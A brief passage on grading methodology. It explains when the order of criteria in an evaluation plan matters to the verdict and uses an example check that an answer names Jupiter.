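The order of criteria needs the most care because it is often meaningful. For example, a plan's first check might be that the answer names Jupiter. If the plan explicitly ranks this check above the others, moving it to the end shouldn't change the verdict. If only the order indicates priority, shuffling the checks also changes the instructions, so a different verdict may be correct.
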